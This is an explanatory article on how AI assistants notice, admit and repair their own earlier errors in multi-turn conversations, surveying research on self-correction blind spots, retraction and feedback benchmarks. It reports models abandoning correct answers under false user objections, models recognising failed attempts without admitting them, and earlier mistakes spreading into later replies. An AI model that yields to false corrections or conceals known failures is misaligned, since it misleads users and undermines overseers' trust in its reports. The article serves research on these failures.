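# How AI assistants recover from their own earlier errors in a conversation

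## What counts as recovering from an earlier error in a dialogue?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, which their developers have trained to take one side of a conversation. Each message from the user or the assistant is a turn. The assistant produces its next turn from the history, which is all the previous turns, so an error in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later one. The assistant may build on the error or correct it, and researchers study how often it does each and how training could change that.

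In an invented example, a user planning a family dinner asks for the date of Thanksgiving in the United States in 2027. The assistant wrongly answers Thursday, November 18. The holiday falls on the fourth Thursday of November, which is the 25th that year. The user then asks for a plan for the week, and the assistant writes one in which the turkey comes out of the freezer on Sunday the 14th and relatives fly in on Wednesday the 17th. The plan also includes a shopping list for eight people. The user then asks, "Isn't Thanksgiving on the 25th?"

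Suppose an assistant gives a holiday's date as the 18th instead of the 25th, then helps plan the flights, the turkey and a shopping list. A full recovery takes four steps. First, the assistant notices the error, which researchers can only infer from what it writes. Second, it says that the earlier answer was wrong, which counts as acknowledgement whether or not a fix follows. Third, it replaces the 18th with the 25th. Fourth, it updates whatever depended on the old date, moving the flights to the 24th and the turkey to the 21st but leaving the shopping list unchanged. Repair, for an assistant, means the last two steps, in which a later turn corrects the wrong content and updates what depended on it.

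An assistant can easily complete one of these steps without the others. It might apologize and then repeat the same plan, which acknowledges the error but doesn't repair it. It might also correct the dates without mentioning the old ones, and a user who has already bought tickets for the 17th may miss the change. A reply that gives the right date but leaves the flights unchanged may do more harm than the original mistake, because the plan now looks as if it has been checked.

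Recovery can also start in different ways. In the example, the user objects, but the assistant could have gone back to the date on its own while writing the plan. Taking back its own answer unasked counts as a retraction, even if the assistant never gives the right one. New information may reveal an error too. For instance, the user might paste in a school letter that lists the holiday break as November 24 to 26 and ask for help with something else. The letter contradicts the plan, though nobody has pointed out the conflict. If the family instead moves the dinner to Saturday, the plan must change, but that change doesn't mean the assistant made a mistake.

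### When the user is the one who is wrong

Suppose instead that the assistant had correctly given the 25th and the user had replied that it was the 18th. This is a false correction, a user's claim that a correct answer is wrong. If the assistant agrees and rewrites the plan, it introduces an error. The exchange looks like a successful repair, with an objection, an apology and new dates, and a reader would have to check a calendar to tell the two apart. A test that counted every changed answer as good would reward giving in. Researchers therefore need to know whether the answer was right before the challenge and whether it was right afterward.

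| | Later answer right | Later answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier answer wrong** | Corrected | Still wrong |
| **Earlier answer right** | Kept | Abandoned |

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after a challenge, which is the number of corrected answers divided by the top row's total. The capitulation rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, which is the number of abandoned answers divided by the bottom row's total. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, correction rate *c* and capitulation rate *k*, its accuracy after the challenge is *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. A model that is usually right has more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct, so even a modest capitulation rate can lose more right answers than a high correction rate gains.

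In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 math word problems, half of them unsolvable. They challenged every answer in three ways, asking "Are you sure?", asking the same question with the model's answer repeated in it, and suggesting an answer, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?" A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 at first got 95% of the solvable problems right. After "Are you sure?" it corrected more than 60% of its few wrong answers but kept only 57% of its right ones. These rates imply that its accuracy fell to about 57%. Some of that fall may come from the grading, because an automatic rule looked for a final answer in a set format and could have marked a reply wrong if it stood by its answer without restating it.

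The researchers chose 36 for the challenge because it solved none of the problems. A user can be right that an answer is wrong and still be mistaken about what should replace it, so Lachenmaier and colleagues split the "still wrong" cell into answers that stayed the same and answers that changed to a new error. The table also covers only the answer itself, so a reply that corrects Thanksgiving to the 25th but leaves the relatives arriving on the 17th counts as "corrected".

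### Repair between people

The word "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used a large collection of taped conversations to describe how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. They called the part of the talk that needs repair the trouble source. They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it, a difference that the word "correction" obscures. Either the speaker of the trouble source or someone else can take each step, which gives four combinations, and any attempt can fail.

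In one of their recordings, a speaker says it is about three o'clock. The listener asks what time it is, hears "three" again, and says they thought it was earlier. The first speaker answers, "Oh, two. Sorry." The listener started this repair and the speaker completed it. The Thanksgiving example has the same form if the assistant fixes the plan after the user's question. If the assistant had caught the date error unprompted, it would have both started and completed the repair, as the user would have if they had given up and rewritten the plan themselves.

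Schegloff and colleagues found that people in conversation mostly self-repair, meaning they fix problems in their own talk. They called this a preference, a technical term for how conversation is organized, not for what speakers want. The speaker gets the first chances to make a repair, in the same turn and in the short pause after it. Listeners hardly ever interrupt to point out trouble, and they often let a slight gap pass before they step in. Even then, they mostly point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they plainly know the answer. Listeners rarely correct the speaker outright, and when they do, they tend to soften the correction into a guess or a question, such as "Isn't Thanksgiving on the 25th?" Instead of accepting a correction, the speaker can confirm the original version, as an assistant should when the correction is false.

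This account of repair only partly applies to AI assistants. In conversation analysis, repair doesn't require an error. A speaker searching for a forgotten name is doing repair, and many audible mistakes are never repaired. For assistants, the term is narrower and always involves wrong content. The timing also differs. Schegloff and colleagues found that nearly all repair begins within three turns, counting the one that contains the trouble source. In the Thanksgiving example, those turns are the wrong date, the request for a plan and the plan. The user's question comes one turn later, when a week of arrangements already depends on the wrong date. Human conversation offers few models for that situation. Listeners are also good at prompting repair when they share the speaker's knowledge, but a user who asked for the date may well not know it and so is less likely to catch the error.

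### Across turns and within one reply

Recovery across turns concerns errors that reach the user because the model didn't check its answer or the check failed. Many models also correct errors before answering, which can look like the same skill. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, describes models that first write a hidden chain of thought, which is reasoning that users see at most in summary. Suppose a model writes "November 18" there, counts the Thursdays and changes the date to the 25th. The user sees only the right date. The model has nothing to acknowledge, because nobody has acted on the wrong date and no plan depends on it.

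*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, formalizes the difference. It defines the history before reply number *t* as *h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ), where each *q* is an input such as a user's message and each *r* is a reply. Leaving aside extras such as retrieved documents, the assistant is a policy π(*r*ₜ | *h*ₜ), which assigns a probability to each possible next reply given that history. In the example, *r*₁ is the wrong date, and it is part of the input to the plan, *r*₂, and to every later reply. Consistency with earlier turns usually makes a reply better, but in a flawed history, one in which an earlier assistant turn contains an error, it carries the error forward.

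The survey also distinguishes static tests from interactive ones. In a static test, researchers fix the conversation in advance and judge the model's next reply. In an interactive test, each user message depends on what the model has just written. A static test can show whether a model repairs an error planted in the history, but not whether it would have done so before the user acted on the error.

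An error in an assistant's earlier messages may not be its own. The 2025 Model Spec notes that developers may submit a conversation containing assistant messages that the assistant never wrote. Researchers call text on-policy when the model being tested or trained produced it, and a model may treat its own mistakes differently from planted ones. The Model Spec also explains that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, perhaps without the user's knowledge. The model could then lose access to a wrong date but still see the plan based on it.

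### What developers ask for and how they train for it

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on October 29, 2026, and organizes the company's guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section on human oversight is more closely related to admitting mistakes. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. The section is about human control over AI systems, so how far it applies to small errors, such as a wrong date in a holiday plan, is open to interpretation.

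The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec classed ordinary mistakes, such as giving an incorrect medication dosage, as execution errors. To reduce their impact, it listed avoiding factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information to decide for themselves. It did not list correcting an earlier answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new edition combines execution errors and misaligned goals into one category, "failures originating with GPT", and would have kept them separate. For error recovery, the older division is more useful because a model that miscounts Thursdays needs a different remedy from one that pursues the wrong aim.

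OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user's false correction, such as mistakenly insisting on the 18th, is one such premise. Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasizing character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. These documents state aims, and OpenAI concedes, in a line quoted by KIberblick, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

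Much of the training that brings models closer to their developers' aims relies on comparisons. A person, or sometimes a judge model (a language model that grades replies), reads two replies to the same conversation history and marks the better one. The two replies and the verdict form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes in a history and a reply and returns a score, higher for the sort of reply that tended to win. The assistant then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. An assistant learns to admit and repair mistakes this way only if replies that do so win their comparisons. In the usual final-turn pair, only the last assistant turn differs and only that turn is judged, so both replies inherit any error in the history, which limits what the assistant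 can learn from the comparison.

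## Do models notice their own mistakes before anyone points them out?

Most language models that researchers have tested rarely retract a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can identify the error when asked about it separately. Models that reason at length before replying catch far more of their errors within a single reply. There is less evidence on errors made several turns earlier, and most of it shows those errors making later answers worse.

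A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. If it never learned which Thursday Thanksgiving falls on, rereading its answer won't help. Tests of whether models notice their own mistakes therefore need errors that the model has the knowledge to catch.

### Errors the model has the knowledge to catch

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) built a separate test set for each model they studied, using two kinds of question that small models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asks for a child of a named parent, such as a child of Joe Jackson.

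If a model named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York, the researchers separately asked the same model where Clinton was born. If it answered Chicago, its own knowledge contradicted its earlier answer, and the example went into the test set. They dropped wrong answers that the model couldn't have caught this way. They also included right answers, so that a model that took back everything would score badly.

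In the test, the reply already contains the answer "Hillary Clinton" and the model continues from there. It can stop or add that Clinton was born in Chicago and so doesn't fit. Yang and Jia counted any such admission as a retraction. They used a larger Llama model to identify retractions, and its labels matched human labels on 77 of 80 examples. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts, and precision is the share of its retractions where the answer was wrong.

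| Model | Recall, birthplace questions | Precision, birthplace questions | Recall, parent questions | Precision, parent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 26% | 90% | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 99% | 2% | 88% |

These models are usually right when they retract an answer, but they fail to retract at least three-quarters of their known errors. Larger models do better; the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3.1 retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, and 91% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

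The retractions might be missing because the model detects the error but doesn't mention it, or because it doesn't detect the error while it is writing. To find out which, Yang and Jia looked at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text at each layer. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate right answers from wrong ones in 2,400 examples from three unrelated quiz datasets. They then applied the probe to the hidden state at the end of the model's own answer. They interpret the score as the model's momentary belief about whether the answer is right.

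On the retraction tests, the score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. This supports the second explanation, in which the model mostly represents "Hillary Clinton" as a correct answer while writing it, and its knowledge about Chicago has no effect until something brings it up. Momentary belief also differs from uncertainty. Three measures of Llama3.1-8B's uncertainty distinguished retracted answers from kept ones only 51 to 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

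To test whether the belief causes the retraction or is only correlated with it, the researchers changed the belief directly. They averaged the hidden states for right answers in the quiz data, subtracted the average for wrong answers, and called the difference *v*. While the model processed the last piece of its answer, they replaced its hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v* (toward "right") or *h* − α*v* (toward "wrong"), where α sets the strength. Pushing toward "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing toward "right" brought retractions close to zero.

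Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after it answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama3.1-8B ended its reply right after the answer 74% of the time, which left it no chance to correct itself. Pushing the model toward "wrong" cut that to 0.2%. When the researchers only added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, recall rose from 26% to 57%. Adding "is" had no effect on the parent questions.

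Steering makes a model more likely to doubt its answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When "is" was added and Llama3.1-8B was steered toward "wrong", it retracted 97% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, but only about half of the answers it retracted were wrong. Half of the answers in that test set are right, so it must have retracted nearly all of those too.

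Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, improved the model's judgment. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B to write "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. Recall on new birthplace questions rose from 26% to 85%, while precision fell from 90% to 78%. On the parent questions, recall rose from 15% to 90% and precision from 77% to 90%. The original probe tracked the truth more closely in the fine-tuned model, and the original steering direction still controlled retraction. Training had apparently made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate, and those beliefs still drove retraction.

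But the birthplace figures imply that the model also took back more of its right answers, about 24% compared with about 3% before. The training and test questions were of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that the habit would carry over to other conversations.

### The same error in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors uncorrected because they lack the necessary knowledge or because they fail to use it. Each test case contains a planted error, such as "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1. In one version, the error opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words end the user's message, and the model answers in a new turn. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it in its own reply.

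The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models really made. Tsui measured how often a model reached the right final answer in each version. If *p*ₘ is that share when the error is in the model's own output and *p*ᵤ is the share when it is in the user's message, then

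blind spot = 1 − *p*ₘ / *p*ᵤ.

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error came from the user or from its own output, and 1 means it never recovers from its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the word problems when the error came from the user and 65.5% when it came from its own reply, a blind spot of 33%. On the trivial questions, the figures were 99.7% and 42.7%, a blind spot of 57% that lack of knowledge can't explain.

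The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. Over the three problem sets, it averaged 41% for Sonnet 4 and 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models miss their own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as part of a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, which shows that they could have caught them the first time. The true share of catchable errors may be higher, because a model that misses the error in the user's message too may lack the knowledge to catch it or may have failed again to use that knowledge. Yang and Jia's tests avoid this ambiguity by first confirming that the model has the knowledge, but they cover only short factual answers.

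Tsui acknowledges another limitation, which is that the two versions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether the model is continuing a reply or starting a new one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. An assistant that made a mistake three messages ago matches neither version, because the error is its own but it is starting a new reply.

### Why models pass over their own errors

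Tsui thinks this happens because models see few examples of anyone correcting themselves. Developers train a model on sample replies before release, and the people who write those replies tend to submit only the finished version. Tsui counted correction markers such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in eight public training sets. In the five ordinary sets, the median example had none. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 markers per example. The count is crude, since "However" often has nothing to do with a mistake, but the difference is large. Tsui suspects that preference data adds to the problem, because raters favor polished replies over ones that make a mistake and then correct it.

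An experiment supports this explanation. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 worked examples that contained errors and corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76%. The improvement showed up on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model had learned to recheck its work more generally. Tsui attributes a large share of the drop, but not all of it, to the corrections.

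Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error worked even better, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct themselves but needed a trigger. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the figure doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues' "Are you sure?" challenge showed that this risk is real.

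Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between a model's average hidden states in the two versions of the test gives a direction that tracks whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's. Shifting the hidden state along this direction, so that the model's own error resembled a user's more closely, generally led to more corrections. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in that direction, so it seems to work differently, perhaps because people who write "wait" usually go on to reconsider something.

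### A proposed mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's hidden state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing. The matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in the hidden state at one step, *h*ₜ₋₁, alters the hidden state at the next, *h*ₜ. Multiplying these matrices over *T* steps gives a matrix *F*, whose spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks every disturbance toward zero; otherwise, at least one disturbance persists or grows.

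According to the paper's main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. The idea is that a growing error makes the model at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one. An error in the user's message supposedly doesn't grow this way because it enters as fixed text.

Another theorem covers words such as "Wait". It assigns each word a sensitivity κ, which is the size of the change that the word makes to the hidden state, divided by the sum of that size and the size of the hidden state itself. The result always lies between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, the word triggers self-correction exactly when

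κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The two theorems don't fit together. Only models with ρ ≥ 1 are supposed to have a blind spot, and for them the threshold is zero or negative. The paper puts ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of about −0.13. Any word would exceed that, so the formula can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". According to the paper, the threshold is vacuous in this range, and reinforcement learning must first bring ρ below 1. Yet "Wait" worked on Tsui's models without any further training.

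To reproduce Tsui's result, Petrova and Vejsiu compare a sensitivity of 0.243 for "Wait" with the threshold of about 0.026 at ρ = 0.95. But their main theorem implies that a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. The two text models in which they report a large blind spot have ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31.

The proofs also have problems. The algebra behind the threshold shows that κ must be smaller than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the stated conclusion is that it must be larger. The main proof assumes that a model's own error is a disturbance in its hidden state while a user's error is ordinary text, but in Tsui's experiment both errors are ordinary text that the researcher inserted.

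The reported results are too inconsistent to support the theory. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the paper's four text models before any correction, the same figure as Tsui's average over 14 models. Another table gives the four models' individual rates as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Tsui's explanation, that the blind spot comes from training data, has better support because changing the data changed the blind spot.

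### What reasoning models change

In Tsui's tests, the blind spot was close to zero for reasoning models. It was sometimes negative, meaning they recovered from errors in their own output slightly more often than from the same errors in a user's message. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own output, averaged over the three problem sets.

| Model without reasoning | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
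|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (thinking on) |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% (thinking on) |

The Qwen3 rows are useful because each compares the same model with thinking on and off. Qwen3-14B recovers from about one planted error in eight with thinking off, and from more than four in five with thinking on. The model is able to recover in both modes, but does so reliably only with thinking on.

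Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" but also keep exploring alternatives they don't need. Whether reasoning helps depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ones that answer more directly. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the direct models recovered more often and scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%).

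Self-checking also weakens when the model has more to read. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), two reasoning models started fewer self-checks when a math problem came with a long input. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of their reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the recheck worked better after the extra text was removed. A long conversation may weaken self-checking in the same way, while also giving the model more earlier work to check.

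A model may notice a failure without telling the user. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Before training, the model admitted failure in about two-thirds of its failed attempts. The training rewarded correct solutions and didn't directly reward admitting failure. The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of attempts, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

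The training made admissions slightly rarer on average, but its main effect was to make them unpredictable. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects nothing but rounding, and the admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. The rate also varied widely in larger models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, although their puzzle scores varied more too.

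Checking an answer and admitting that it failed turned out to be separate steps. In the main Countdown setup, the models nearly always reached a point in the reply where they could begin an admission, but they differed in whether they made one. Admissions became more frequent and more consistent when the researchers inserted the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples. Adding a notice that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not further improve consistency. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore test a model that admits its failures and then release one that does not admit most of them.

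### Errors several turns back

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a model catches an error in the same reply that contains it. In a conversation, the assistant starts a new turn after its mistake, and the user has usually moved on. The new turn could help, since Tsui's models did better when they were starting one. But the assistant may also judge its own earlier work more leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate code more favorably when it appears in their own earlier turn than when it appears in a user's message.

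*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeated their own mistakes. Models answered difficult questions with citations, then took two follow-up questions from another model playing the user. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 later repeated 20.5% of the wrong references from its first reply on research topics, and with thinking it repeated 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 3.9%. Thinking didn't help the older GPT-5, which repeated 5.4% without it and 9.4% with it, though these rates rest on only 16 and 21 repeated references.

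If a bad reference doesn't reappear, the model hasn't necessarily corrected it. The follow-up question may not have required it, and the user would still have the bad citation. The counts therefore measure how often models built on an error, not how often they repaired one. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the overall rate of unsupported claims rose in later turns when the task required citations but fell in coding, probably because coding conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to small fixes.

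The same thing happens in real users' conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) studies these conversations using three open reasoning models and one leading model. It describes "context pollution", in which reasoning errors and invented facts from a model's past replies spread into later ones.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Pigeonholing* by planting errors. They filled a conversation with turns in which the assistant gave the same wrong answer to a problem, and the user asked the problem again without ever objecting. Repeating the question gave the models an easier chance to correct themselves than most conversations do. Even so, after five such turns, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. Earlier wrong answers from the assistant also lowered their accuracy on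 spatial reasoning problems by 37%.

Seven small open models then took a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The planted answer was a randomly chosen wrong option, so a model guessing among the three wrong options would repeat it in about a third of its errors. The models repeated it in 45% to 87% of their errors after two planted turns, and in 75% to 99% after ten. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted errors only weakly predicted its accuracy with them.

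Every earlier assistant turn contained the error, so Nam and colleagues' results show what happens as mistakes accumulate, but not whether a single mistake loses influence after several turns about something else. The influence of the assistant's own turns varied with the subject. In coding, a wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than the assistant's past mistakes. On controversial questions, models reversed their usual position 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared in their own earlier turns and 18% of the time when the user held it.

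Thinking may protect against some of this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures accuracy at the hundredth turn of a long task while varying how many earlier answers were wrong. More errors in the history led to more new errors, and making the models larger didn't help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But in Nam and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy still fell, although it used a limited amount of thinking. Getting the next step right is also easier than going back to repair earlier mistakes.

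Sometimes a model finds the right answer in a later turn but doesn't keep it. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) follows conversations that start from a false answer and finds that models often waver in later turns. In one conversation, the model answered a question about a satirical musical on L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, with *The Book of Mormon*. When the user later wrote "Great! Continue.", the model briefly named the correct show, then went back to defending its first answer.

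## When a user points out a real error, does the model fix it?

Models usually fix a real error when a user points it out, at least if the user explains what is wrong. Some errors remain even after repeated feedback from a critic that knows the right answer. Models from 2025 stopped improving after a few rounds, even though they still had wrong answers to problems they should have been able to solve. The best coding agents of late 2026 fail most of their tasks on the first turn of a conversation but can solve most of them by the eighth. These results only cover correct objections, not false ones, which can make a model abandon a right answer.

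### How often users correct assistants

The largest records come from coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands in a software project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

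Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work. For example, one user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work, and in a failure report, the user tells the agent that the result is broken. Some of this pushback reflects a developer's taste or a change of plan, so the 46% figure is not an error rate. The developers were also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the project behind the logging tool.

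A stricter definition gives a much lower count. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for breakdowns revealed by a developer's objection. They recorded each breakdown once and discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them. In 20,574 sessions, they found about 13 breakdowns per 100 user messages in code editors and 5 per 100 at the command line. The SWE-chat sessions also come from the command line, so most of the gap between 5 and 46 probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

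Only 9% of the breakdowns in the logs had a visible resolution. Of those resolutions, 91% came after the developer pushed back, 3% were corrections the agent made by itself, and in the rest the developer took over. These figures don't measure how often agents fix their errors, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. The 3% also understates self-correction, because the data include only breakdowns that a developer objected to at some point.

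In general chat, complaints often aren't about errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) extracted negative feedback from public collections of conversations. Users repeated or rephrased the request, pointed out a problem with or without correcting it, or asked for clarification. A model then judged that 48% of this feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. Someone who gets a pasta recipe and then asks for it to be vegan is adding a preference rather than pointing out an error.

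People mostly make corrections by writing another message, which leaves the wrong answer in the conversation history. In a user study in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94% of participants said they typically do this, 35% said they edit an earlier message, and 24% said they restart the conversation. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 people.

### An early test of responses to feedback

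Many early tests of longer conversations used follow-up messages that had little to do with the model's previous reply. *FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains 591 short conversations in Chinese in which the user's second message gives feedback on the model's first answer. It separates error correction, where the first answer is wrong or unsatisfactory and should change, from response maintenance, where it is good and should stand.

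In one error-correction problem, a monkey climbs 3 meters up a 20-meter tree each minute and then slides back 2. The prewritten answer, that it reaches the top in the 20th minute, is wrong. The user asks, "Will the monkey still slide down after reaching the top of the tree?" The monkey doesn't slide back once it reaches the top. It is at 17 meters after 17 minutes, and its next climb takes it to the top, so the correct answer is 18 minutes. GPT-4o graded the model's second attempt against a checklist, which gave 0.2 points for the net gain of 1 meter per minute, 0.3 for explaining that the monkey doesn't slide back at the end, and 0.5 for the answer of 18 minutes.

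Of the 27 models tested, even the top four scored about 60 out of 100 or lower at correcting errors in mathematics and reasoning. Most models were about as good at correcting errors as at keeping good answers, though several open models were better at keeping good answers. Each model had one chance to respond, and the flawed answers were prewritten, so the test didn't measure how a model handles its own mistakes or what happens when the user keeps trying to correct the model.

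### Ten rounds of well-informed feedback

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives models up to ten rounds to fix their own wrong answers. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model explains the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it has been given along with a worked solution where one exists. A filter masks the correct answer if it appears in the explanation. The solver then receives the question again, along with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

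Problems are dropped from later rounds once the model answers them correctly, so accuracy after round *k* is the share of all problems solved by that round, and it cannot fall. The design therefore tests only whether the model corrects real errors, and can't show whether it would abandon a right answer.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback in the main experiment. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams, graduate-level science, and five-digit multiplication, both in ordinary arithmetic and by the rules of hexadecimal (base 16).

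Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a target, which is what an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback. Faulty feedback lowers the target. Accuracy typically rose fast for two to four rounds and then leveled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, even the best solvers ended 15% to 25% below the target. On GPQA, the graduate science test, they ended 3% to 8% below. The Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver scored above 20% on the hexadecimal version.

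To find out why problems stayed unsolved, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the two Claude solvers' remaining failures on four tasks. Depending on the task and solver, it labeled 63% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", which means any failure to use good feedback accurately, whether the solver disregarded an explanation or tried to follow it and couldn't. It attributed at most 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

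Lack of ability can't explain all of these failures, though. On a question with four options, a solver that never repeats a rejected option will be right by its fourth attempt, but many solvers kept returning to the same one or two answers. Told only that its answers were wrong, Llama 4 Maverick still had about 14% of the GPQA questions wrong after ten rounds.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for this friction and found little support for any of them:

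- **Confidence.** They measured it as the average probability that the solver gave to each piece of text in its first answer. On multiplication problems, it predicted neither final accuracy nor the amount of improvement.
- **Familiarity with the data.** Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how often a model had probably seen the people and things in a trivia question during training. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on popular subjects than on obscure ones.
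- **Complexity.** The number of reasoning steps that a problem should require had little correlation with resistance.
- **Inherently stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap.

The confidence result agrees with Yang and Jia's finding that a model's uncertainty barely predicts which answers it will take back. But text probabilities are a crude measure of confidence, and the researchers did not examine the models' internals for something like the momentary belief that Yang and Jia's probe detected.

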